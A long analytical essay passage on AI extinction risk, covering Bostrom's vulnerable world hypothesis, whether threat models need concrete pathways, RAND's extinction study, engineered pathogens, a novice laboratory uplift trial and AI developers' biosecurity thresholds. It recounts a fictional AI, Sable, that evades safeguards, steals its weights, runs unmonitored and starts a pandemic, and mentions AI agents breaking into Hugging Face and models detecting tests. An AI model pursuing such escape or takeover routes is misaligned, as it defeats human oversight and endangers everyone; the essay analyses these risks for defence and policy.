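If destruction were easy enough, one system or alliance would not have to get far enough ahead to overpower the rest. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed blessings and moderate harms). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

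His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common household materials. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Nobody knew bombs would be hard to make until physicists did the research. If they had been easy to make, governments could have tried to ban nuclear physics, but other scientists would eventually have worked out how to make them.

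Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation. People also have a wide variety of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

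Suppose that one person in ten million belongs to this group, or 820 people worldwide. If all of them could get a devastating weapon, and each had a 1 percent chance of using it successfully in a given year, the world could expect about eight such attacks a year. If only 10,000 specialists could make the weapon, the expected number of them in this group would be 0.001. The danger can therefore rise enormously because more people gain access, even if no one becomes more intelligent or more malicious.

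Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. This threshold is well below extinction, though he also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that requires an existential catastrophe. He doesn't claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

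In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, applies this idea to AI. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use and could end humanity, or kill more than 90 percent of it. He argues that the danger lies in the power such knowledge gives, whether people or out-of-control machines hold it. A deep understanding of nature tends to bring both benefits and dangers. Quantum mechanics, for instance, helped produce semiconductors, much of modern medicine, and nuclear weapons. Superintelligent AI could find in a few years what people might have taken centuries to discover, or might never have found.

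Nielsen therefore thinks that concentrating on rogue AI is a mistake. People who find a machine revolt implausible may dismiss the whole risk, while people who fear one may work on alignment. That work reduces some dangers, but it also makes AI easier to sell, which speeds up the discovery of destructive technologies. An obedient AI would not make a vulnerable world safe, because somebody else could build one without its restrictions. He argues that the case for existential risk does not depend on whether AI stays under control, though he does not predict that it will.

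Nielsen thinks the best objection is that societies have usually dealt with the dangers of new technology as they arose, and would have AI to help them do so again. He answers that this works only if the dangers arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. But one adviser's mistake doesn't show that institutions will usually be too slow. Nielsen admits that the subject is still at the stage of toy models. He and an acquaintance he respects have opposite hunches about whether the world is vulnerable, and neither can prove the other wrong.

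If a recipe for ruin exists and would kill everyone, some version of the general claim is true, but superintelligence matters little. Anyone who got hold of the recipe could destroy humanity, even a person of ordinary intelligence. The general claim could also be true if no recipe for ruin exists. A superintelligence might be able to kill everyone only by a method that needed thousands of factories, which no cult or lone fanatic could copy.

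The two dangers also call for measures that conflict. Buterin wants powerful AI to be widely distributed so that no single AI can dominate, and he fears that a rogue AI could take over a central system of surveillance and defence. Bostrom considers much stronger policing and global governance as ways to protect a vulnerable world, because wider access means more people who might misuse what they know. Kokotajlo prefers international regulation of AI development, which he thinks could be reasonably likely to work even if attack is generally easier than defence. Buterin proposes making the world harder to damage, whoever attacks it, which would help against both dangers wherever an affordable defence exists.

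## Whether a threat model must name a pathway

Anyone who funds a defence needs some idea of what it has to stop. A pathway, meaning the physical or social steps that lead from an agent's actions to the harm, provides that. Many people who accept the general claim decline to name a pathway, and some of them think asking for one is a mistake.

### The case against requiring a pathway

As with the melting ice cube, people may be able to predict that a stronger side will win without predicting how. Supporters of the general claim often add that humans could not understand a superior mind's methods, so asking what they would be is pointless. We can use chess to test this second claim.

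In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaZero to play chess in less than 24 hours. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, and it then beat Stockfish, the leading chess engine of the time. It rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years, which counts against the view that superior players usually win by means nobody has thought of. When DeepMind's researchers looked inside its neural network, they found many quantities that human players also work out, such as which side has more pieces. Experts can give reasons for and against most of AlphaZero's moves, but they can't always explain why it preferred one good move to another, and a few moves make sense to them only after they have played out several continuations.

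AlphaZero mostly did what good players already do, but more accurately. An AI in conflict with people might also rely largely on familiar methods, so a list of known pathways would cover much of what it might do. But understanding a move after it is played is easier than foreseeing it, and the experts who can explain AlphaZero's play would still lose to it. The board game Go is a less reassuring example. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that some commentators took for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have chosen it about once in 10,000 times. Both games also have fixed rules that people have studied for centuries, which makes them easier to understand than a war or an economy.

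New weapons have come from discoveries that planners could not have listed in advance. A general in 1900 who wrote down every way he could think of to destroy a city in one morning would have left out nuclear fission, which scientists discovered only in 1938. As Kraus explains, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to draw on areas of science that people don't yet understand. But the general could still have said that the missing weapon would have to release a great deal of energy and that somebody would have to get it to the city. An AI with unknown technology would likewise need energy, materials and some way to reach people on remote islands.

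Another argument is that showing one plan would fail does not rule out others. Researchers at the RAND Corporation examined how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) replied that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods.

That is correct, but refuting a plan can still change the odds. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent, and attributes three percentage points to three particular plans and the other two to everything else. If none of the three plans can work, the estimate should fall to about 2 percent (2 ÷ 97). This calculation treats the plans as separate hazards, like earthquakes and floods. An agent that finds one plan unworkable can try another, so the estimate should fall by less.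 But if all three plans fail for the same reason, such as the number of places where people live, that reason may also defeat plans that nobody has examined.

### What is missing without one

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), accept that a superintelligence could conceivably cause human extinction. But they argue that any path to extinction would pass through checkpoints where people could see the danger growing and intervene. For instance, AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligence could do without people only after somebody had automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centre construction. Automating each of these would take years and be hard to miss.

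These checkpoints show why a pathway is useful, since nobody can watch for warning signs without some idea of the steps. But checkpoints only help if people stop when they reach one. A company would automate a chip factory because it was profitable, and most people would see it as ordinary progress. Richards and colleagues also start from a list, theirs being three ways in which one species has driven another to extinction: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. They argue that AI by itself cannot do any of these at present. The objection about unlisted plans applies to this list as much as to RAND's.

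A probability is also hard to estimate without a pathway. An engineer can estimate how often a dam will fail from records of how high the river rises and how often the gates jam. Someone with no steps to study has to rely on an overall guess or on reference classes, and Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Richards and colleagues compare the argument for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs everything else. The comparison is a little unfair, because the case for concern doesn't need an infinite harm. A 1 percent chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to an expected 82 million deaths, enough to justify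 a great deal of effort. But a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million gets 8,200 expected deaths, fewer than many ordinary dangers cause every year. To persuade the sceptic, a supporter has to defend the 1 percent figure, which is difficult without describing any way AI could cause extinction.

### What could count against the claim

The AI company Mechanize made a related complaint in an essay answering critics who say its work will destroy the world, which S.K. republished with replies on the forum LessWrong. Mechanize argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have no testable theory. If their theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, and none about the systems before them, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". It adds that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI's friendliness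 is weak evidence about its real goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Mechanize objects that this reasoning would cast suspicion on anybody. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

S.K. replies that no current model could survive without people or take over the world, so none would gain anything by trying. If so, both sides would expect to see no plots, and their absence can't settle the matter. A better test is whether systems misbehave when they could gain something smaller, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. This is evidence that trained systems can pursue goals nobody gave them, but not that they would kill people to achieve them.

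Mechanize's complaint is mainly about what AI systems would want. Naming a pathway would not answer it, because showing how an AI could kill everyone does not show that it would want to.

The general claim that some possible mind could destroy humanity is hard to falsify in the same way as the claim that a twenty-metre snake exists somewhere. Finding one such snake would prove the claim, but no number of failed searches would refute it. The claim about minds is also hard to prove, because a conclusive demonstration would leave nobody to record it. It is easier to test narrower claims, such as whether a given system can complete a given step against given defences in a given time. For example, the claim that an amateur with an extra queen can beat the best chess engine was precise enough for a retrained engine to refute it.

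How much evidence to demand, and from whom, depends on the decision. A drug company has to show that its product is safe, and a regulator can reject the drug without explaining how it would have harmed patients chemically. Many people who fear superintelligence want its developers to bear the same burden of proof. But a drug company can run trials on a few volunteers, and there is no equally safe trial of a system that might overpower everyone. Requiring proof of safety may therefore amount to a ban, and development may in effect be permitted if critics must first prove a complete route to extinction. Studying a danger takes much less evidence to justify than closing an industry, so a person may reasonably accept the general argument as grounds for research and ask for more detail before agreeing to close the industry.

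### The Sable story and the double bind

Yudkowsky and Soares offer one detailed pathway, in three chapters about a fictional AI called Sable. In Kraus's summary, Sable gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of its own weights and runs it where nobody is monitoring it. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a true superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that can copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and eventually sends probes into space.

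Kraus points out that each obstacle Sable overcomes is also a place where people could build a defence. In the story, Sable begins to think in a language its makers can't interpret, which more cautious researchers might treat as a reason to stop. Better company security might prevent the theft of the weights, and better laboratory security might prevent the pandemic. Kraus also suggests using cheap, fast AI models to search another system's memory and emails for signs of a plot.

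He finds the human characters less believable than the machine. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it just as carelessly. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks but blame human hackers. The plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. That last assumption looks even weaker now that investigators have traced the Hugging Face break-in to AI agents and published the results.

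Defenders of the general claim complain, with some reason, that critics call a specific story far-fetched and a general argument vague. One reader commented on the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND that it "could have done with a concrete example", and another asked for a strategy that an AI could actually use. Mechanize makes both criticisms of a single book, objecting that its theoretical arguments are vague and that a whole part of it is fiction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments from debates about AI risk, includes the view that extinction scenarios are "magical thinking" because they have no basis in how AI works.

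The two criticisms are compatible if each is applied to the right claim. A story can at most show that one route is possible, so it is fair to attack a step that could not happen, but not to treat the story's low probability as the probability of extinction by any route. Defenders also have a problem if they answer every attack by saying the story was only an illustration, because a story in which every step fails does not illustrate a possible route.

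A detailed story can't be more probable than the class of events it belongs to. Sable's route to covering the Earth with power plants has about eight steps. If each had an 80 percent chance of success given the ones before it, the chance of completing all eight would be about 17 percent (0.8⁸). If an AI instead had three independent ways to carry out each step, each with the same 80 percent chance, it would fail at a given step only 0.8 percent of the time, and its chance of completing all eight would be about 94 percent. The actual chance depends on whether the AI has such alternatives, and on whether a failed first attempt would alert people who could block the next one.

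Detail also makes a story feel more likely. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Forecasters gave a higher probability when the question also included a Soviet invasion of Poland, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. The Sable story's vivid detail may therefore lead readers to overrate it and to underrate the general argument, which gives them nothing to picture.

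A convincing pathway may also be dangerous to publish, because a terrorist could use it to kill millions of people. Anyone who knows of one has good reason to keep quiet, so public examples are likely to be less convincing than the best ones that specialists know. Their weakness is therefore not strong evidence that no better ones exist. But other people can't check an argument that relies on a secret pathway. Software researchers face a similar problem when they find a security flaw, and they often report it privately to the maker before telling the public. A threat model can also state what an attacker would need, in what quantities and against which defences, without explaining how to get it.

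### RAND's attempt to disprove its own hypothesis

RAND worked at roughly that level of detail in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team were a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical at first. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to prove themselves wrong, considering only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try.

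The team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change to find the constraints an AI would have to overcome. It found no plausible way to cause extinction with nuclear weapons but could not rule out pathogens. It also concluded that very potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, though it was unclear how much AI would add to that risk. From these cases it drew four requirements, and concluded that an AI that didn't meet all four would fail. The right-hand column below, which is not RAND's, gives a circumstance in which each requirement might not hold.

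| Requirement | RAND's reason | Possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | None of the three scenarios could kill everyone by accident | An AI takes the land and energy people need, and is indifferent to them |
| Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | These systems create the threat | People operate the systems on the AI's behalf |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | The AI would need human help and enough time | People notice but can no longer stop it |
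| The ability to keep running without people | Killing the last survivors would take further action after society collapsed | The harm continues by itself, as with a gas that stays in the air for centuries |

RAND's own analysis offers some support for the last exception. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the minimum capabilities the report gives for the greenhouse gas scenario, and surviving without human maintainers is not among them. The requirements are still useful because developers can test for several of them before a system could do harm. But they describe the three routes RAND studied, and the first requirement may be wrong for other routes.

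RAND concluded that extinction in these scenarios would be plausible only if someone deliberately sought it, and that even then the attempt would face significant constraints. Vermeer adds that it is "not absurd" to think AI could one day kill everyone. He also thinks someone could plausibly build a system that meets all four requirements, perhaps without intending to.

The word "conclusively" makes RAND's hypothesis very hard to disprove. Even three scenarios that each had an even chance of killing everyone would not have disproved it, because none would have been conclusive. The failure to disprove it is therefore only limited reassurance. Examining each weapon separately may also have made extinction look harder than it is. The report, as quoted by The Sociable, says a capable adversary might "employ multiple methods together", so that one method would only have to kill the survivors of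 another. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI could take control first and decide what to do with people later.

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution because he thinks it makes sense only if people care little about the benefits of AI. But people can care a great deal about the benefits and still turn them down if the danger is large enough, so the argument depends on the size of the danger. His other recommendations are easier to accept: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and investment in AI safety research. The first three would also help against human attackers.

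### Breaking a pathway into steps

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) proposes a common format for pathways. Each begins with a hazard (a potential source of harm), which an event turns into a consequence. The paper applies this format to six kinds of risk, including the four below.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model that can help to make them | Someone releases a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
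| Cyberattack | A model with offensive skills | Someone carries out an attack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains, or international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates biological weapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general abilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |

The format makes it easier to see where to add a defence. In Chin's biological example, a developer releases a design tool, and a malicious person uses it to help design, produce and release a pathogen. Developers can limit the tool at the start of the sequence, and health authorities can limit the pandemic at the end.

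Chin found much less material on sudden loss of control. He observes that arguments for this risk usually do not describe the physical steps to catastrophe, and he had to take his example from a work of fiction. The row in the table doesn't spell out most of the steps that Lee and other sceptics dispute, including how the AI would get laboratories and drone factories, and how its weapons would reach everyone. Chin's historical comparison for weapons of mass destruction is the American anthrax attack of 2001, which killed five people. A threat model for extinction has to explain how an attack could kill everyone rather than five people, and Chin doesn't estimate the probability or severity of his scenarios.

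He says scenarios are lacking because people who worry about sudden loss of control mostly want to prevent superintelligence or make sure it has the right goals, so they focus on the start of the sequence. Knowing the later steps would be of little use if nothing could stop a misaligned superintelligence once it existed, but very useful if people might still stop it before it escaped the laboratory or in the first week of a pandemic. The dispute over whether to name a pathway therefore arises partly from the dispute over whether humanity could fight back.

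In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add a longer sequence for disasters that end in extinction. AI is involved in something hazardous, which has real effects that spread widely. People fail to interrupt it, a catastrophe follows, and the survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each transition needs its own evidence, so proving that an AI can break into a computer network does not prove that the resulting damage would spread, or that nobody would recover. They also warn that blocking a step makes one pathway safer but may leave others open.

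They separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering from it:

*P* = *p*(1 − *Q*) + *r*

Here *P* is the probability of an existential outcome, *p* is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome after such a catastrophe. The last term, *r*, covers existential outcomes without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human control. Suppose *p* is 10 percent, *Q* is 80 percent and *r* is zero. Then *P* is 2 percent. Now suppose a better warning system prevents more than half of the catastrophes, mostly the milder ones, so that *p* falls to 4.5 percent and *Q* to 67 percent. *P* is then 1.5 percent. Humanity is safer, even though it is less likely to recover from the catastrophes that still happen.

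The equation is true by definition, so it can't show how large the danger is. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates for it, and they leave several of their other formulas without units or a way to measure the terms. The paper is useful as a checklist for writing a threat model, but it offers little new evidence about any particular pathway.

### Using pathways without a complete list

A threat model can name pathways without claiming to have found them all, and researchers can use each one to test the general claim. They can choose the most promising pathway, state the AI's resources and the defences it faces, and look for a step that fails. If no step failed, that one pathway would be enough to show that an AI in those circumstances could destroy humanity. If many different pathways kept failing at the same step, sceptics would have better grounds for doubting the general claim, and defenders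 would know which step to protect.

Some defences do not depend on guessing the right pathway. Preventing an AI from stealing its own weights would hinder any plan that needs an unmonitored copy. Tracking how much of the chip and electricity supply still depends on people would give warning of any plan in which the AI has to outlive them. Other defences, such as stricter rules for a particular kind of laboratory, are specific, and nobody would think of them without a pathway in mind.

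Nobody can say exactly how much of the risk lies in routes no one has listed, but it should depend on how hard people have looked. A team of three at RAND studied three routes, which is a modest search for a question this large. More work on those routes would also help, because the team could not determine whether engineered pathogens are a likely extinction risk.

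## Engineered pathogens

An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing microbe that somebody has designed or altered. People name this pathway most often when they explain how an AI could kill everyone. It appears in the Sable story, *AI 2027*, and Chin's example of sudden loss of control, and RAND chose it as one of its three routes.

The idea appeals mainly because a contagious disease copies itself. A bomb affects only the area around it, so hitting more places takes more bombs. A disease that began with one person would need just 33 doublings to reach 8.6 billion people, more than are now alive, and infected people would carry it to new places. Real outbreaks slow down well before that, as they run out of people to infect. Still, a pathogen seems to offer what premise 3 of the general argument needs, which is a way for a being with few resources to do enormous damage. Much of the design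 work is also reading and analysis, which AI systems do well. And a pandemic would leave data centres and power stations standing, although it would kill the people who run them.

No epidemic in recorded history has come close to killing everyone. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the 14th century, and the survivors rebuilt their societies. But natural epidemics aren't designed to kill people, so they are only a partial guide to what an agent could do with a pathogen.

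### Where an attack can fail

An attacker would have to design, produce and release a pathogen, the pathogen would have to spread, and anyone who wants extinction would then have to kill the survivors. A pathogen that looks deadly on a computer may be mild in people. Lee's point about experiments applies here, because nobody can find out how a new disease would spread through eight billion people without starting the epidemic. Production requires a laboratory, materials and skilled people, and suppliers or colleagues may notice the attempt.

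The release may reach very few people, or the pathogen may escape by accident before the attacker is ready. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts worked through a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Once a disease is spreading, people can stay apart, close borders and look for treatments, and some live so remotely that they may never catch it.

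A defender can stop an attack at any of these points. But an attacker can retry laboratory work that fails in secret, while a failed release that makes people ill gives everyone a warning.

### Reach and lethality

Let *N* be the number of people alive, *r* the share of them that the disease reaches, and *f* the share of those reached who die. Then

survivors = *N*(1 − *rf*)

In a world of 8.2 billion people, a disease that reached everyone and killed 99.99 percent of them would leave about 820,000 alive. If the same disease reached only 99.9 percent of people, about 9 million would survive.

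| Share of people reached | 99% of them die | 99.99% of them die | All of them die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 163 million | 83 million | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 90 million | 9 million | 8.2 million |
| 100% | 82 million | 820,000 | 0 |

The formula treats *r* and *f* alike, so the mathematics alone does not make reach more important than lethality. It does show that the weaker of the two sets the limit, because

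1 − *rf* = (1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *f*)

The first term on the right is the share of people who never catch the disease, and the second is the share who catch it and live. In the 9 million example, 8.2 million people never catch it and about 0.8 million recover. If the disease killed everyone who caught it, the 8.2 million would still survive.

Reach is probably the weaker of the two because people can reduce it without understanding the disease. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed the islands to shipping, and nobody there died of the influenza pandemic. Nearby Western Samoa let in a ship with infected passengers and lost about a fifth of its people.

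People who never catch a disease are also more likely to survive its aftermath than people who recover from it. If 99.99 percent of those infected died at random, a village of 500 would have only a 5 percent chance of having any survivors, and a survivor would probably be alone. An island that kept the disease out would still have its families, boats and farmers. So 820,000 scattered survivors might have worse prospects than a much smaller number living in intact communities.

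Vermeer, RAND's lead author, writes in Scientific American that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 people alive, an attack would have to kill all but one in every 1.6 million.

Even so, RAND judged pandemics to be a plausible extinction threat. It concluded that near-total lethality was probably achievable in principle, and that an AI could spread a pathogen quickly worldwide. The main obstacle it found was isolated communities. Vermeer expects that some would inevitably cut themselves off from a pandemic that threatened the whole species, so an AI would have to infect them or kill them another way. His argument assumes that people learn of the danger before the disease reaches them, so early detection matters a great deal.

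According to The Sociable's summary of the RAND report, an AI would need either human helpers or generally capable robots for the physical work. It would need them again to find the survivors, and by then most of its human helpers would be dead. RAND expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. The more people the pandemic killed, the harder it would be for the AI to kill the rest, unless robots already ran the power stations and repaired the machines.

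RAND's verdict of "plausible" is a cautious one, since the report left open whether pathogens are a likely extinction risk. The analysis doesn't give a probability, but it does identify what would change the assessment. Robots that could keep an economy running without people would remove the constraint on follow-up action, even without new biological knowledge.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of a group that wanted to kill on a large scale and had the means to try. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, assets that outsiders estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, and members with university training in science and medicine. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming. The cult tried several times to spread disease in and around Tokyo, but none of these attempts is known to have killed anyone. In March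 1995 its members instead released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

The chemical attack shows that the cult's biological failures were not due to a lack of will. Its biological efforts seem to have failed at production and release, where money and degrees did not make up for inexperience, haste and secrecy. The cult had also chosen diseases that do not pass easily from one person to another, so even a completely successful attack would have killed many people without causing a pandemic.

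The authorities did not stop the cult's biological work, though. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings in Tokyo, but investigators only established years later that the cult had been trying to spread a disease. The attack failed because the attackers were incompetent, and we can't rely on that if AI can make attackers more competent.

How much AI would have helped depends on what went wrong. An AI adviser might have corrected mistakes that came from ignorance. It would have helped less with clumsy laboratory work, or with followers who were afraid to tell their leader that something had failed. One cult in the 1990s is too little evidence to settle the question, but researchers can measure part of AI's effect by giving some people AI and others only the internet, then comparing their results.

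### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and attempted five tasks representing parts of the work of producing a virus. They received training only in safety and, before the groups were formed, in the basics of using AI.

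The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. Its success rate was higher in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. In the task with the largest gap, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without. People with AI also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They ran this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

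The participants' accounts suggest why the models did not help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because watching someone work teaches things that text does not. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the more technical tasks, and novices couldn't tell that the answers were wrong. People with AI asked for materials sooner, but were about as likely as the others to ask for the right ones. Their confidence in the models fell over the eight weeks, while people in the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

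The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also predicted much higher rates, 12 percent and 27 percent, which suggests that people who know the field underestimate how hard the practical work is for beginners.

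The trial was easier than a real attack in some respects, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, or combine the separate tasks into a single project. But it also understates the danger, since an attacker might be a trained scientist, have more than eight weeks, or use better models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

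No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published, so the best controlled evidence about practical laboratory work comes from systems several generations old. It also comes from people using AI as an adviser, so it is weak evidence about an AI that directs experts or robots on its own initiative.

### The developers' thresholds

AI companies test their models against thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. According to MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed one of the company's decisions, CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the very specialised experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to make new ones.

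Anthropic has treated several models as having reached CB-1, but none as having reached CB-2. It wrote in June 2026 that its CB-2 decision on a model called Mythos 5 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Its successor Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did not reach CB-2 either. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results of an exercise in which specialists each used the model on one of two demanding research scenarios. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days; the estimate for an earlier model was 8.4 days. But no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for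 feasibility, and the model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

So the model saved experts a lot of time on plans that probably would not have worked. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision, but he wants the company to say what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. Otherwise, each model can be slightly better than the last without any of them clearly crossing it.

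OpenAI's High and Critical levels mark a roughly similar divide. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced in July 2025 that the company would treat that product as High in biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's card of November 2026, which puts its newest models at the same level. The rating stayed the same through 16 months of rapid progress, so the category is too broad to show how much the risk has grown. Mowshowitz doubts that the new models deserve the Critical label, but is not very confident of this.

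A model's refusals can make it look less capable than it is. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for approved biology laboratories, with the same weights but fewer refusals. On one test of hazardous knowledge, Rosalind answered 78.3 percent of the questions correctly and refused 9.4 percent, while Astra answered 63.3 percent correctly and refused 29.2 percent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). To correct for refusals, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each one as a right answer. Rosalind scored 85 percent on this measure, above the 80 percent that the company takes as a sign of High capability.

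A model may also hold back if it detects that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Newer tests come closer to measuring the abilities an AI would need to work without people. One in OpenAI's November card measures how much of a simulated laboratory project, with harmless organisms, a model can carry out by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another, which gives the model a hypothesis and the background to an experiment and asks how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. OpenAI checks the answers against 21 experimental results that academics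 have not yet published. Good predictions would let a project run fewer experiments, one of the shortcuts Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to take. However, a simulated laboratory leaves out practical problems such as contaminated samples and broken freezers, and the novices in the 2025 trial failed in a real laboratory.

A model could cross both companies' thresholds by helping experts design a new biological weapon that killed thousands of people and then stopped spreading. Extinction would also require a weapon that reached nearly everyone and some way to deal with isolated survivors, and neither threshold covers these requirements.

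The thresholds determine which safeguards a company applies. Anthropic's public model blocks most biology research tasks, and organisations can apply for access to a version with fewer restrictions. But in August 2026 the company disclosed that its biological filters had been missing from its contractors' exchanges with the models for 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). The trial with novices provides less evidence about scientists than about any other group of users.

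### Cleaner air, early detection and treatment

In the fatal ending of *AI 2027*, biological weapons spread unnoticed until they have infected almost everyone, and drones then kill the few survivors. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that such a clean victory is unlikely in a world with advanced defences. Limits on AI models help prevent the design and production of a pathogen. Buterin's proposals address the later stages of an attack, and would work whether the attacker was a person or a machine.

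A disease's reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out. Buterin suggests that better air could cut transmission by a factor of four. Tests that detected infection within hours, so that infected people could stay at home, could cut it by a factor of three, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). A disease with an *R* of 15, about as contagious as any now known, would then have an *R* of 0.83.

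The individual factors are illustrative rather than measured, and multiplying them assumes that the defences don't overlap, though they probably would. If infected people already stay at home, filters in offices have fewer infections left to prevent, and they don't protect the rest of the household.

Weaker defences could still save a great many people. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the share of people a disease eventually reaches satisfies

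*r* = 1 − e^(−*Rr*)

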